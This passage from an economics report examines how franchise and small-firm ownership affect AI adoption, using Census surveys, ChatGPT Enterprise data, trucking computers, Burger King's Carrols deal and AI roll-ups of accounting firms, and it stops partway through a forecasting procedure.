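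A low share could have causes other than franchisees. The software may not be ready, or early results may be poor enough that any owner would wait. Comparing franchised restaurants with the roughly 675 US restaurants that McDonald's runs itself can help separate these explanations. If 80% of the company-run restaurants have the full package at the end of 2030 and only 40% of franchised ones do, ownership is the most likely reason for much of the gap, provided the two groups are similar in sales and building age. If both are at 40%, the technology or its cost is the more likely cause. A gap in 2027 would be much weaker evidence about ownership, because headquarters normally tries new systems in its own restaurants first.

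ArchIQ should be counted separately from the remodels. If it were running in 80% of US restaurants by the end of 2030 while only 40% had new kitchens, franchisees would have slowed the construction but not the AI. If both were at 40%, bundling ArchIQ with the remodels would probably have slowed the software too.

McDonald's may also change the terms before any of these dates, as it did in November 2018. It could publish a target for the year with its annual results in early 2027. Larger contributions, faster rent relief or a cheaper design would probably raise the share finished by 2030. In that case, the franchisees' resistance would have raised what McDonald's paid, and measuring only the delay would understate its effect.

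## AI use in small and large firms

Many AI tools require no building work. A franchisee who rejects McDonald's $800,000 package can still buy a chatbot subscription and use it to write job advertisements. Business surveys also count this kind of use, so they are a good way to check whether small firms lag behind large ones.

### What the Census Bureau asks

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Its sample has 1.2 million firms, and each gets the questionnaire about once every 12 weeks. The AI question reads "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in any of its business functions?" and covers the previous two weeks, with voice recognition and virtual agents among the examples listed. A restaurant with AI order-taking at its drive-thru should therefore answer yes, but so should a florist who used a chatbot once in that period to write a leaflet.

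In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged the results for each firm size across six successive surveys, the last of which ended on October 4, 2026.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

AI use rises with firm size only above 50 employees. Below that, size makes almost no difference, and the smallest firms use AI slightly more than those with five to 19 employees. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, so for the great majority of firms, a small difference in size does little to predict AI use. Allen also cites research finding that younger firms, which are more often small, are active AI users. This may explain why the smallest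 firms use AI more than their size would suggest.

The gap in AI use between the largest and smallest firms has not closed this year. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers December 2025 to early May 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer, a gap of more than 17 points. Over that period, use grew only among firms with 20 or more employees. The smallest firms have gained since then, but no faster than the largest, and in October the gap was 17.4 points.

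By a rough calculation, firms with one to four employees are a little over a year behind large firms in AI use. Large firms were at about 30% in late January 2026 and have gained about 1.3 points a month since. If they had been rising at the same pace before that, they would have passed 23.3%, the rate for firms with one to four employees, around August 2025. Nobody can check this against earlier surveys, because the Census Bureau asked a narrower question until November 2025. Later surveys may not be fully comparable either, because the questionnaire has used the term "Super Intelligence or SI" since October 19, 2026, to comply with an executive order.

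AI use varies at least as much by industry as by firm size. In early May, about 14% of retailers used AI, compared with 39.7% of firms in the information sector, which includes software and publishing. That 26-point gap is wider than the gap between the largest and smallest firms. If small firms are more common in industries such as retail, industry explains part of the difference in AI use between small and large firms.

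Evidence from outside the United States supports the same conclusion but is less detailed. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, with higher rates at younger and more productive firms. In *From the firm- to the application-level*, Castellacci (2026) reviewed 44 recent studies of firms and concluded that AI use is concentrated in large, young firms that were already using a lot of digital technology.

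### Why the surveys disagree

The 69% figure is hard to reconcile with the Census Bureau's figures. Even within the United States, estimates for late 2025 ranged from 10% to 78%. Most of the estimates in the table come from Allen's comparison of three surveys and from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes about 117,000 responses to a longer set of AI questions that the Census Bureau added to its survey. The lowest comes from *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which quotes the last result from the Bureau's old question.

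| Measure | Period | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | October 2025 | 10% | Yu and colleagues |
| Firms using AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | Bonney and colleagues |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |
| Workers using generative AI in their jobs | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
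| Firms using language models, according to executives, weighted by employment | November 2025 | 54% | Allen |
| Firms using any AI, according to executives, weighted by employment | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |

Most of the increase from 10% to 18% comes from a change in the wording of the question. A restaurant that used a chatbot for its job advertisements would have answered no when the Census Bureau asked whether it used AI to produce goods or services, and yes when the bureau asked about any business function. Castellacci cites another study of American firms that got 7% and 17% from a similar difference in wording.

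The share of firms that use AI is 18%, but those firms employ 32% of workers. The first figure counts a bakery with three staff the same as a retailer with 300,000, while the second weights firms by employment. Firms with 250 or more employees make up only 0.9% of American firms but employ 56.2% of workers.

Weighting raises the Census Bureau's figure from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap with the 78% from executives. Most of the gap must come from who answers and what they count as use, although Allen thinks the biggest reason for the differences is probably that the surveys sample different populations and count different units. Executives are likely to know what their firm has bought, and Allen suggests they may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Census respondents may think only substantial use counts, and about one in ten answered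 that they did not know.

Surveys of workers also count people who use AI that their employer never bought, such as employees who pay for personal accounts. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. So in at least 5% of firms, staff used AI although the firm itself reported none. Allen cites earlier surveys in which employees used AI without their managers' knowledge or approval. By August 2026, 55% of workers used AI, according to a Census Bureau survey reported by Newsroom America.

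The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The Census Bureau's figure for AI use among all businesses was 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The higher figure appears to come from the payment records of Ramp, a corporate card issuer whose customers probably buy more software than the average firm.

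Counting a firm as an AI user if any employee uses AI favors large firms, because they have more employees. If one worker in 50 used AI regardless of firm size, a firm with four employees would have an 8% chance of having at least one user, and a firm with 250 would have a 99% chance. The gap in the Census figures is much smaller, so people in small firms quite possibly use AI as much as people in large ones, or more.

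### The ChatGPT Enterprise study

OpenAI's account records show what firms bought and used, so they avoid the weaknesses of self-reporting. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026, updated in August) linked records of ChatGPT Enterprise to the finances of US public companies. ChatGPT Enterprise is a version of the chatbot that an organization buys and manages centrally for its staff. Three of the five researchers work at OpenAI and the other two were its paid contractors, so the company was studying its own customers.

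Public companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely than others to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, and those in the top 5% were 9.8 points more likely. These differences are large, since only about 3% of the companies in the data were adopters. The true gaps are probably larger, because the researchers included all the non-adopters they could identify but, to protect commercial information, only a random sample of adopters. The gaps were similar, at 7.2 and 11.3 points, when comparing companies within the same industry and year, so they do not simply reflect large companies being in industries that suit chatbots.

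Among companies that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, larger ones used it less per employee, with fewer weekly users, fewer messages and less generated text. For example, a hypothetical company with 10,000 employees might have 1,500 weekly users, or 15%, while one with 500 employees has 150, or 30%. A count of adopters includes each company once, regardless of this difference. Scanners followed a similar pattern in grocery stores, where chains with large market shares adopted them sooner but took longer to spread them across their stores.

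Much of the growth in AI use came after organizations had bought the product. The amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced for customers increased sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and almost fourfold among organizations that already had it by June 2025. The date a firm adopted AI is therefore a poor guide to how much it uses.

Chatterji and colleagues note that their study provides no evidence about small private firms. The median non-adopter had 424 employees, so more than half of both adopters and non-adopters would fall into the Census Bureau's largest size class. The study therefore compares large firms with very large ones. The link between size and adoption could be steeper, flatter or irregular among firms with 10 or 50 employees.

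The data also leave out personal accounts and OpenAI's other subscription plans, and a company that the researchers classed as a non-adopter might be paying another supplier for a similar chatbot. These gaps matter most for small firms, which have less need of a centrally managed product. An owner who buys ordinary subscriptions for six staff has adopted AI, but the researchers would not count the business as an adopter even if it were publicly traded.

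Two other results are relevant to restaurants, hotels and shops. Among otherwise similar companies, those with more physical capital per employee, such as buildings and equipment, were generally less likely to adopt AI. Companies that had spent more over the years on administration, sales and management were more likely to adopt it. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that such companies are better at finding uses for AI, training staff and changing the way they work. An independent restaurant is nearly the opposite, with a lot of equipment per worker and hardly any administrative staff.

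### Subscriptions and AI built into a site

Whether small size slows AI adoption depends on how much of the cost is fixed. A chatbot subscription has a monthly price per user and needs little more than a computer or phone. Other AI has to work with a site's equipment, records or workflow. Someone has to connect it, test it and train staff, and much of that work costs the same for a small site as for a large one.

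Suppose a chatbot saves a firm $1,000 a year for each employee who uses it, and each subscription costs $300 a year. The firm gains $700 per employee whether it has three employees or 3,000. Now suppose a system that plans stock and shifts also saves $1,000 per employee a year, but connecting it to the firm's records costs $30,000. An owner who wants the money back in 3.5 years needs at least nine employees, because 30,000 / (1,000 × 3.5) is 8.6. These numbers are invented, but the size threshold works the same way as it did for the mechanical reaper. The subscription has almost no threshold, though an owner who decides alone has to spend time choosing it.

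The size gap appears to be small for subscriptions. In the survey of executives that Allen used, the share of firms using language models, the technology behind chatbots, was similar in every size group except the largest. Small firms also mostly report uses that a general chatbot can handle. *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (Scribner, 2026) reports a survey of 2,474 owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs training program. Productivity was the most common use, at 66%, followed by marketing text at 64% and strategy at 55%. Only 15% used AI to write or fix software. Owners who sign up for a business course are probably more ambitious than most, so the survey is more reliable on how small firms use AI than on how many use it.

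The gap is much wider for AI that needs specialists. The research group Indeed Hiring Lab ranked American firms by how many jobs they advertised on the Indeed website in 2025, and counted those that mentioned AI in at least one advertisement. The share was 1.3% in the smallest third of firms, 11.1% in the largest third, and 49.9% in the top 1%. Some of this difference arises because firms that post more advertisements have more chances to be counted. If one advertisement in 100 mentioned AI at every firm, a firm with one advertisement would have a 1% chance of being counted and a firm with 100 would have a 63% chance. Counting job advertisements also misses firms that hire an outside supplier to do the work, as small firms usually do.

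Few large firms have built AI deeply into their operations either. Yu and colleagues used a language model to score how companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, described their use of AI in their annual reports to regulators. In 2025, 11% had made AI a core part of their business, and another 10% were using it in production with stated financial goals. Technology companies made up about two-thirds of these two groups. Outside the technology sector, companies with more employees did not score higher. Companies are cautious in annual reports because they must not mislead investors, and they may leave out smaller projects.

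Small firms are only about a year behind large firms in using AI, mostly for writing, marketing and searching for information, and most large firms have not adopted it for these tasks either. Bonney and colleagues found that firms used AI least in distribution, production and sourcing, where it would have to work with equipment, stock and suppliers. If large firms start using AI in those functions, they can spread the fixed costs over hundreds of sites, so small firms could lag by more than a year in using AI in kitchens, warehouses or workshops.

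Counting the firms that use AI also doesn't show how little most of them use it. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of firms that used AI in a business function used it in three or fewer. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. A small firm that starts such limited use a year late has probably lost little.

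### AI inside software that firms already have

A software supplier can remove much of the fixed cost for each firm by doing the work once. In the example above, connecting AI to one firm's records cost $30,000. If a company that supplies tills to 2,000 shops spends $600,000 connecting AI to its product, the cost is $300 per shop. An owner with one employee would recover that in under four months. The till already holds the shop's records, and the staff already use it.

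Sawang and Sornlertlamvanich (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Maturity in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises*, argue that small firms normally depend on software suppliers, consultants and cloud services for new technology instead of building their own systems. The paper develops a theory from earlier research and does not measure how many firms get AI in this way. Suppliers' plans to add AI to their products don't measure it either, because owners may never use the new features.

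Castellacci describes how KPMG, a very large accounting and consulting firm, used an AI assistant that SAP sells with its business software. KPMG gave the assistant 200,000 pages of its own documentation on moving clients from one system to another. Coding errors halved, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. Any competitor could buy the same assistant, so the advantage came from KPMG's archive and the work of choosing which documents to include. An independent hotel that switches on an AI feature in its booking system avoids most of that work but gets roughly what every other customer gets.

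There is little direct evidence of how many small firms use the AI features in tills, booking systems and accounting software. In survey data, Bonney and colleagues found firms that used AI in a business function although none of their workers used it for tasks. An accounting program that sorts invoices automatically would produce that pattern, but so would a chatbot that answers customers on a website.

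The average number of AI tools that small firms use rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 in three years, according to Hale (2026) in *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI*. Small firms may have stopped experimenting, or they may be using more AI within the one or two programs they already had, which a count of tools would miss. Castellacci's proposal to count individual applications of AI, and to record whether the firm built or bought each one, would help to distinguish these explanations. Suppliers could answer the question more directly by publishing the share of their customers, by size, who use each AI feature in a given month.

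Owners may also fail to recognize AI in software they have used for years. The Census Bureau's question gives examples, but a shopkeeper whose till started suggesting stock orders after an update may still answer no. If this happens more in small firms, which often have no technology staff, the survey understates their AI use and overstates the gap between small and large firms. The survey could also understate the gap, since the person who answers for a large firm may not know what every department's software does.

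When AI comes as a feature of existing software, an independent is free to choose a supplier that offers it, or switch to one, but a franchisee usually has to use the system that headquarters has approved. If headquarters adds AI to that system, as Domino's could with Pulse, every outlet gets it with an update, whatever its size. If headquarters is slow to do so, a franchisee that wants AI may have to wait longer than an independent would.

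## Buying small firms and franchisees in order to modernize them

An owner who will not install a technology can sell to someone who will. A purchase transfers a site immediately, whereas independent grocers lost sales to chains with scanners over many years. The buyer alone decides whether to install the technology and keeps the whole gain. Whether the purchase is worth its price depends partly on what the old owner did that a salaried manager would not. The best evidence on this comes from a study of trucks.

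### Computers that recorded how truckers drove

American freight companies use both company drivers, who drive the firm's trucks, and owner-operators, who drive their own. Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, explain why both exist. A driver who owns the truck pays for its wear, so has a reason to drive at a steady, moderate speed. A company driver may drive fast and then take a long break, and in the 1980s the company could not tell as long as the load arrived on time. But an owner-operator can refuse a load, so a dispatcher who finds a profitable return trip may have to bargain with the driver to take it.

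On-board computers removed much of the first problem. The simplest, a trip recorder, cost about $500 in 1992 and logged a truck's speed, acceleration and fuel use. More expensive systems also reported its location and carried messages. A company that could see how its employees drove had less reason to leave ownership to the driver, and owner-operators could still refuse loads. Baker and Hubbard therefore expected truck ownership to shift from drivers to companies, especially on long hauls, where drivers had the most freedom to speed and rest.

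The researchers used Census Bureau surveys of 19,308 tractor-trailers in 1987, when almost none had a computer, and 35,204 in 1992, when about a fifth did. Over those five years, the share of trucks driven by their owners fell from 14.6% to 10.1%. The surveys did not follow the same trucks, so the researchers grouped them into narrow segments, such as long-distance hauls of food in refrigerated vans based in California. They then tested whether the owner-driven share fell most in the segments where computers spread the most. Comparing changes within each segment removes the effect of any characteristics of the segment that stayed the same.

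In Baker and Hubbard's main estimate, a rise in computer use from zero to 20% went with a fall of about 1.1 percentage points in the owner-operator share, a quarter of the total decline. The computers might have spread fastest where companies were taking over anyway, so the researchers also used the type of cargo to predict where computers would spread. Haulers of petroleum and chemicals, for example, wanted records to show insurers, whoever owned the truck. With this method, the estimated fall was 2.3 points, about half of the decline.

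The result depends somewhat on the statistical model. A simpler model that included every segment found an effect close to zero, though nearly half of the segments had no owner-operators in either year and so had none to lose. The effect was also smaller between 1992 and 1997, when few companies were adding trip recorders. Fuel use supports the explanation. Long-haul trucks with trip recorders went 0.29 miles further per gallon than those without when a company driver was driving, but only 0.13 miles further when the owner was. At 100,000 miles a year and $1 a gallon, the difference was worth $620 a year, more than the recorder cost.

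Technology does not always favor the larger owner. Baker and Hubbard's *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* examines how onboard computers affected whether companies shipped goods in their own trucks or hired a trucking firm. The computers' monitoring features moved hauls to the shippers' own fleets, while the features that helped dispatchers plan moved hauls to outside firms.

Like an owner-operator, a restaurant franchisee has their own money at stake, and the franchisor relies on that to keep the restaurant well run. AI that monitors staff could weaken that reason for franchising. Burger King has such a tool, Patty, a voice assistant in workers' headsets that can also analyze drive-thru conversations for accuracy and coaching, according to Restaurant Dive. Yet Burger King's parent, which bought a thousand restaurants, is now selling restaurants to franchisees.

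### Burger King's purchase of its largest franchisee

In January 2024 Restaurant Brands International, which owns Burger King, agreed to buy Carrols, the chain's largest US franchisee. Restaurant Brands already held 15% of Carrols' shares and paid $9.55 each for the rest, 23% above their price over the previous 30 days, according to Restaurant Business. The deal closed that May at about $1 billion for 1,023 Burger King and 59 Popeyes restaurants (Foodservice Equipment Reports' *RBI Completes Anticipated Acquisition of Carrols*). That is roughly $920,000 per restaurant.

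The parent planned to spend another $500 million on remodeling 600 of the restaurants, about $830,000 apiece, and then to sell most of the portfolio to smaller local franchisees within seven years. Fortune (2024) reported that the remodeling money would come from Carrols' own cash flow and that the parent would keep only a couple of hundred restaurants for training and testing new ideas.

An ordinary franchisee would struggle to pay for such a remodel. The average US Burger King earned its franchisee a restaurant-level profit of $185,000 in 2025, according to Restaurant Brands International (2026), so $830,000 equals about four and a half years of profit.

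Owning a restaurant for a few years need not cost the parent much. If it buys one for $920,000, resells it for the same price three years later, and could have earned 10% a year on that money elsewhere, it gives up $276,000. The division that holds the Carrols restaurants earned about $40,000 per restaurant in 2025. Three years of those earnings would reduce the net cost to $156,000, well below the $400,000 or so per restaurant that McDonald's may have to contribute to its own program. But the comparison assumes that the next owner pays the full cost of the remodel on top of the $920,000. If the resale price recovers only half of the $830,000 remodel cost, the parent loses another $415,000 and would have done better to offer a subsidy.

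By 2026, the restaurants were selling quickly but the building work was slow. Burger King's parent, Restaurant Brands International, sold about 100 restaurants in 2025, about two years ahead of its original timetable, Restaurant Dive reports. *RBI Reaffirms Growth Algorithm* (2026) gives a target of 300 to 500 company-run Burger Kings in the United States by the end of 2027. The company started with about 920, so it would have to sell at least 420 in two years, about twice the 2025 pace.

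Carrols completed only about 60 remodels in 2025, according to MarketBeat. At that rate, 600 remodels would take ten years. Most would then be left to the buyers, who are smaller franchisees with less money, unless the parent makes remodeling a condition of sale or pays for part of it.

The purchase does not seem to have made remodeling much faster than elsewhere in the chain. Sixty restaurants are about 6% of those Carrols had. Across all US Burger Kings, the share with a modern design rose from 37% in 2021 to 58% in 2025, a little over 5 points a year, partly because old restaurants closed. Carrols may also have started further behind. High building costs slowed remodeling regardless of who owned the restaurant.

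The chain as a whole is behind schedule too. In 2024 it aimed to have 85% to 90% of its restaurants updated by 2028 (Sirtori-Cortina 2024). At the pace of the previous four years, it would reach about 74% by the end of 2028 and 85% in early 2031. On an earnings call in August 2026, Restaurant Brands International (2026) said it was a few years away from having a modern design in almost every US restaurant. That November, Burger King's US president, Tom Curtis, said there was still "a lot of work to do" and invited customers to name the restaurants most in need of a remodel, but he did not promise to remodel any of them (*Burger King Is Rebuilding and Modernizing More Restaurants* (2026)).

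The parent's finance chief, Sami Siddiqui, wants to sell the restaurants to local franchisees who will run them well for customers. Owner-operators had the same advantage in trucking. The parent also wants to reduce its debt, buy back shares and cut its yearly capital spending from about $400 million to $300 million, all of which is easier with fewer restaurants to maintain.

### Buying firms in order to install AI

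Other buyers intend to keep what they buy. Private equity firms have done roll-ups, which combine many small firms in the same trade into one company, for decades. Venture capital firms, which normally take stakes in young technology companies, began doing roll-ups too when AI became good enough to do office work. General Catalyst and 8VC are building them in call centers, accounting and property management, according to Mascarenhas in *Venture Capital's Latest Strategy*.

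General Catalyst set aside $1.5 billion of the roughly $8 billion it raised in 2024 for what it calls its creation strategy, Fortune (2024) reported. InforCapital says about half of that is for buying firms and adding AI. General Catalyst first picks an industry. In Sourcery's *Inside General Catalyst's $1.5B AI Roll-Up Engine*, Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst describes narrowing 70 industries to ten based on how much of the work AI could do. General Catalyst then founds a company, which builds the software and proves that the automation works before it starts buying firms. The extra cash from the first firms helps to pay for the next, at prices that traditional buyers can't match (TechCrunch's *The AI services transformation may be harder than VCs think*).

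Titan, which buys companies that run other firms' computer systems, raised $74 million, developed its tools and then bought RFA, a New York firm with more than 400 clients in financial services (Private Equity Wire's *General Catalyst backs AI-driven IT services platform Titan with $74m investment*).

In *Our Investment in Titan*, General Catalyst argues for buying firms instead of selling them software, because AI raises productivity only when a firm builds it into its core work, not when it adds the software on top of old systems. Hourly billing is another obstacle, because a firm that bills this way loses income when software shortens the job. General Catalyst says law firms still equate time with value. A new owner can change a firm's pricing along with its software.

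The same investor says the companies it backs aim for growth of 10% to 20% a year and often for profit margins of 30% to 40%, about double what the purchased firms earned before. An invented example shows what these targets require. A firm has $10 million in yearly revenue, pays $6 million in wages and earns $1.5 million in profit. The buyer pays $12 million for it, or eight years' profit. InforCapital says that AI could automate up to 30% of client work in Titan's industry. The table assumes that wages fall in proportion to the work automated and leaves out the cost of the software.

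| Share of work AI takes over | Yearly profit | Payback on $12 million | Payback at a 60% higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 million | 8.0 years | 12.8 years |
| 15% | $2.4 million | 5.0 years | 8.0 years |
| 30% | $3.3 million | 3.6 years | 5.8 years |

The 30% row gives a margin of 33%, so the investor's two claims are consistent, but only if the firm uses every saved hour to cut its wage bill or do more paying work.

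### Results at one group of accounting firms

Thrive Holdings, an arm of the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, part-owns a group of American accounting firms that began in 2023 as Crete Professionals Alliance and took the name Current in 2026. In mid-2025 the group planned to spend more than $500 million over two years buying accounting firms and equipping them with AI based on OpenAI's models, according to Reuters' *Thrive-backed accounting firm Crete to spend $500 million in AI roll-up* (2025). International Accounting Bulletin reported that the group had more than 20 firms and over $300 million in revenue at the time. A year later Current reported almost 30 firms, more than 2,000 employees and over $500 million in revenue.

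Current has also published results, which few buyers of this kind have done. In the 2026 tax season, its partner firms processed 7,000 returns with Tax AI, a tool built with OpenAI engineers who work alongside the accountants. Current says that preparation took 31% less time on average, with accuracy of up to 98%. It also describes an accountant who spent 15 hours on returns that had taken 180 the year before, which is clearly not typical. These are the company's own figures from firms in a pilot, and they include no comparison with similar firms that didn't use the tool.

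The gain is still small for a group of this size. If a return normally takes five hours, which is a guess, the tool saved about 10,900 hours, or a year's work for five or six people. If a return takes 20 hours, the tool saved a year's work for about 22 people, or 1% of the staff.

The pilot also came about two and a half years after the group started buying firms, and Current was still helping its other firms adopt the tool in mid-2026. So the purchases did not bring AI into the firms quickly, partly because the technology was much weaker in 2023.

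### How much of accounting investors have bought

Current's $500 million in annual revenue is about a third of 1% of American accounting, assuming the industry takes in roughly $150 billion a year, or half of 1% if it takes in $100 billion. Current added about $200 million in revenue between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If ten groups each added that much every year, their combined yearly gain would be about 1.3% of a $150 billion industry.

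Investors of all kinds have bought far more. Roughly half of the 25 largest US accounting firms have completed private equity deals or are pursuing them, according to Thomson Reuters, which sells software to accountants. Britton (2026), in *What Grant Thornton's acquisition of CBIZ actually signals*, judges the four largest too big for private equity to absorb, so the deals must be among the other 21. If those 21 take in a fifth of the industry's revenue and investors get into 12 of them, all of average size, the 12 would hold about 11% of the industry. This estimate is rough because it counts unfinished deals and leaves out investor-owned firms below the top 25.

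Most of these investors did not buy firms to install AI. Citrin Cooperman, for example, has bought more than 20 firms since a private equity firm invested in it in 2021. Its larger size may make AI more worthwhile, but a change of owner is not evidence that anyone is using it.

### What limits the buyers

Sellers can ask for a price that includes part of the expected gain from AI. Long Lake, one of General Catalyst's companies, agreed in May 2026 to buy Amex GBT, a business travel company, for about $6.3 billion. Liyanage (2026), in *AI Rollup Playbook Reaches Wall Street*, reports that the price was 60.2% above the market value of the shares. In the invented example above, a buyer that pays 60% more and automates 15% of the work needs eight years to recover its money, the same as a buyer that pays the lower price and automates nothing, so the benefit of the AI goes to the seller. Amex GBT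 was also already a single large company, so buying it does not consolidate an industry of small owners.

Borrowing makes delay expensive. If the buyer in the example pays $12 million and borrows two-thirds of it at 10%, interest takes $800,000 of the $1.5 million profit. At the higher price, interest takes $1.28 million, leaving $220,000 a year until AI starts saving money. During a two-and-a-half-year wait like Current's, losing a few good clients could use up that remainder. The $6.3 billion for Amex GBT is more than four times General Catalyst's creation budget, so most of the money has to come from other investors or lenders.

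Many owners do not want to sell all of their firm, or any of it. Current lets its partner firms keep a stake, their local name and their own leadership. This probably wins over owners who would refuse an ordinary takeover, and it gives founders a reason to stay and work hard. But it also keeps some of the divided ownership that a purchase is supposed to end. A founder who owns 30% of the firm bears 30% of the cost and disruption of a new system, and still has enough influence to delay it.

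Licensing rules restrict who can buy accounting and law firms. US states generally require licensed accountants to hold a majority of any firm that signs audits, so investors usually split off the tax and advisory work and buy only that part. Current takes majority stakes in the non-audit businesses, according to BriefGlance's *Think Advisors Joins Crete Alliance in a Landmark Deal for Tax Services*. The accountants keep the audit firm, and both owners must then agree to any use of AI in audits. Most states also bar people who are not lawyers from owning a law firm, so investors there cannot simply buy one.

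Merging the firms is slow even when the investor controls them. Each has its own software, prices and ways of keeping records, and a tool built for one may fail at the next until someone moves its files to a common system. Cohn (2025), in *Crete Professionals Alliance adds Accuity*, counted more than 30 firms in Crete's group after 27 months of buying, about one a month, which leaves little time to integrate each firm before buying the next. Clients and staff who chose a small firm for its partners may leave when the partners do. In trucking, trip recorders could replace an owner-operator's care on the road because speed and fuel use are easy to measure. How well an accountant looks after a client is much harder to record, so the buyer of an accounting firm still needs the old owner's effort.

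## How to include ownership in a forecast of AI deployment

Franchisees and independents have adopted technologies a few months to several years later than single owners, depending on the technology. Anyone forecasting how fast AI will spread through an industry has to decide which of those lags applies and how much it changes the total. Most published forecasts skip this step because they treat a whole country or economy as one adopter.

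### Lags measured by country

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimated that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and estimated an average of 42 years. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, added mobile networks, solar and wind power and electric cars, and estimated 41 years. Newer technologies arrived sooner, with an average lag of 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

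The method compares countries' curves of technology use relative to income. If one country's curve for telephones follows the same path as another's but some years later, the sideways shift is its lag. A downward shift means the country uses the technology less intensively even after adopting it. Comin and Mestieri found that, over two centuries, the gap in lags between poor and rich countries narrowed while the gap in intensity widened.

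These lags start at invention, so they include years when a technology was too crude or expensive for most buyers. Fink and colleagues get 56 years for solar power because they count from the silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954. The lags also end when a technology arrives in a country, which may be long before half its firms use it. An owner's adoption lag starts when the technology goes on sale and ends when that owner uses it, so the 41-year average can't be used to estimate how long a restaurant owner will take to adopt AI.

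The country estimates don't distinguish between owners either. Comin and Mestieri take each technology's lag in each country as given. Fink and colleagues mention older models that link adoption to a firm's size and ownership structure, but make their own estimates by country. Their results hint that the number of buyers matters. They measure 4G by the share of people a network covers, which a few telephone companies decide. Tractors, which farmers had to buy one by one, took 65 years. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tractor dates from 1892 and 4G from 2009.

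### Decades or years

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. They describe four stages: researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt. Better AI speeds up the early stages but does little for the last, where the obstacles are outside the technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses equipment from the middle of the twentieth century although the drawbacks of keeping it are plain. A franchise contract with three years left is a similar obstacle, since a better model doesn't lengthen the contract.

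The strongest evidence on the other side is about individuals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which counts years from each technology's first usable product, finds that 39% to 45% of adults used generative AI by years five and six. Household internet access reached that share at year five, but personal computer ownership took 22 years and electric service took 26.

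Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a year later it had apparently reached only 200 million, and that two months is too short for people to change how they work. They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can release a feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but in 2025, almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, under 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

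Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe the view that highly capable AI could adapt to each organization, fix its own installation problems and learn on the job, while competition pushes firms to adopt it. Past technologies could do none of this, so on this view their slow spread is a poor guide to AI's. Sarma and colleagues think present data cannot settle whether AI will spread faster, because fast uptake with little effect on the economy is consistent with either outcome. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that a slow transformation could still differ in kind from earlier ones, which may be true but doesn't help predict when it will happen.

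Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. One person can start using a chatbot without anyone else's money or consent, but a system that runs a kitchen needs an owner to pay for it and often a second party to approve it. Figures for individual use are therefore a poor guide to how fast such systems will spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI has spread faster than the internet did in the United States, but that reported use by sector ranges from 18% in information to 1.4% in construction and agriculture.

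### Forecasting models without owners

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how spending on AI leads to automation and growth. In the model, a single planner makes every investment to maximize households' consumption over time. Investing quickly costs extra, which slows the planner down, but the planner pays all the costs and receives all the gains, so no split incentive can arise. Epoch AI chose this design to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how markets are organized.

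*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) comes closest to the structure that a forecast including ownership would need, because it gives three groups separate S-curves, with midpoints nine months apart. But the groups are regions with more or fewer AI employers, and all owners within a region follow the same curve. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) finds few formal models of AI's spread. One that it cites treats adoption as an epidemic among 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Such a model can represent how firms learn from one another, which is a separate question from who pays for adoption.

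None of these models has separate owners with their own costs and gains.

### A procedure in six steps

Adding owners takes no new theory. A forecaster can do it for one AI application in one industry as follows.

1. List who decides at each kind of site. This may be the franchisee for a new kitchen and headquarters for an update to software that every outlet already has to use.
2. Find out who pays and who gains, including royalties, rent and any capital contribution.
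3. Calculate the payback period for a typical owner in each group.
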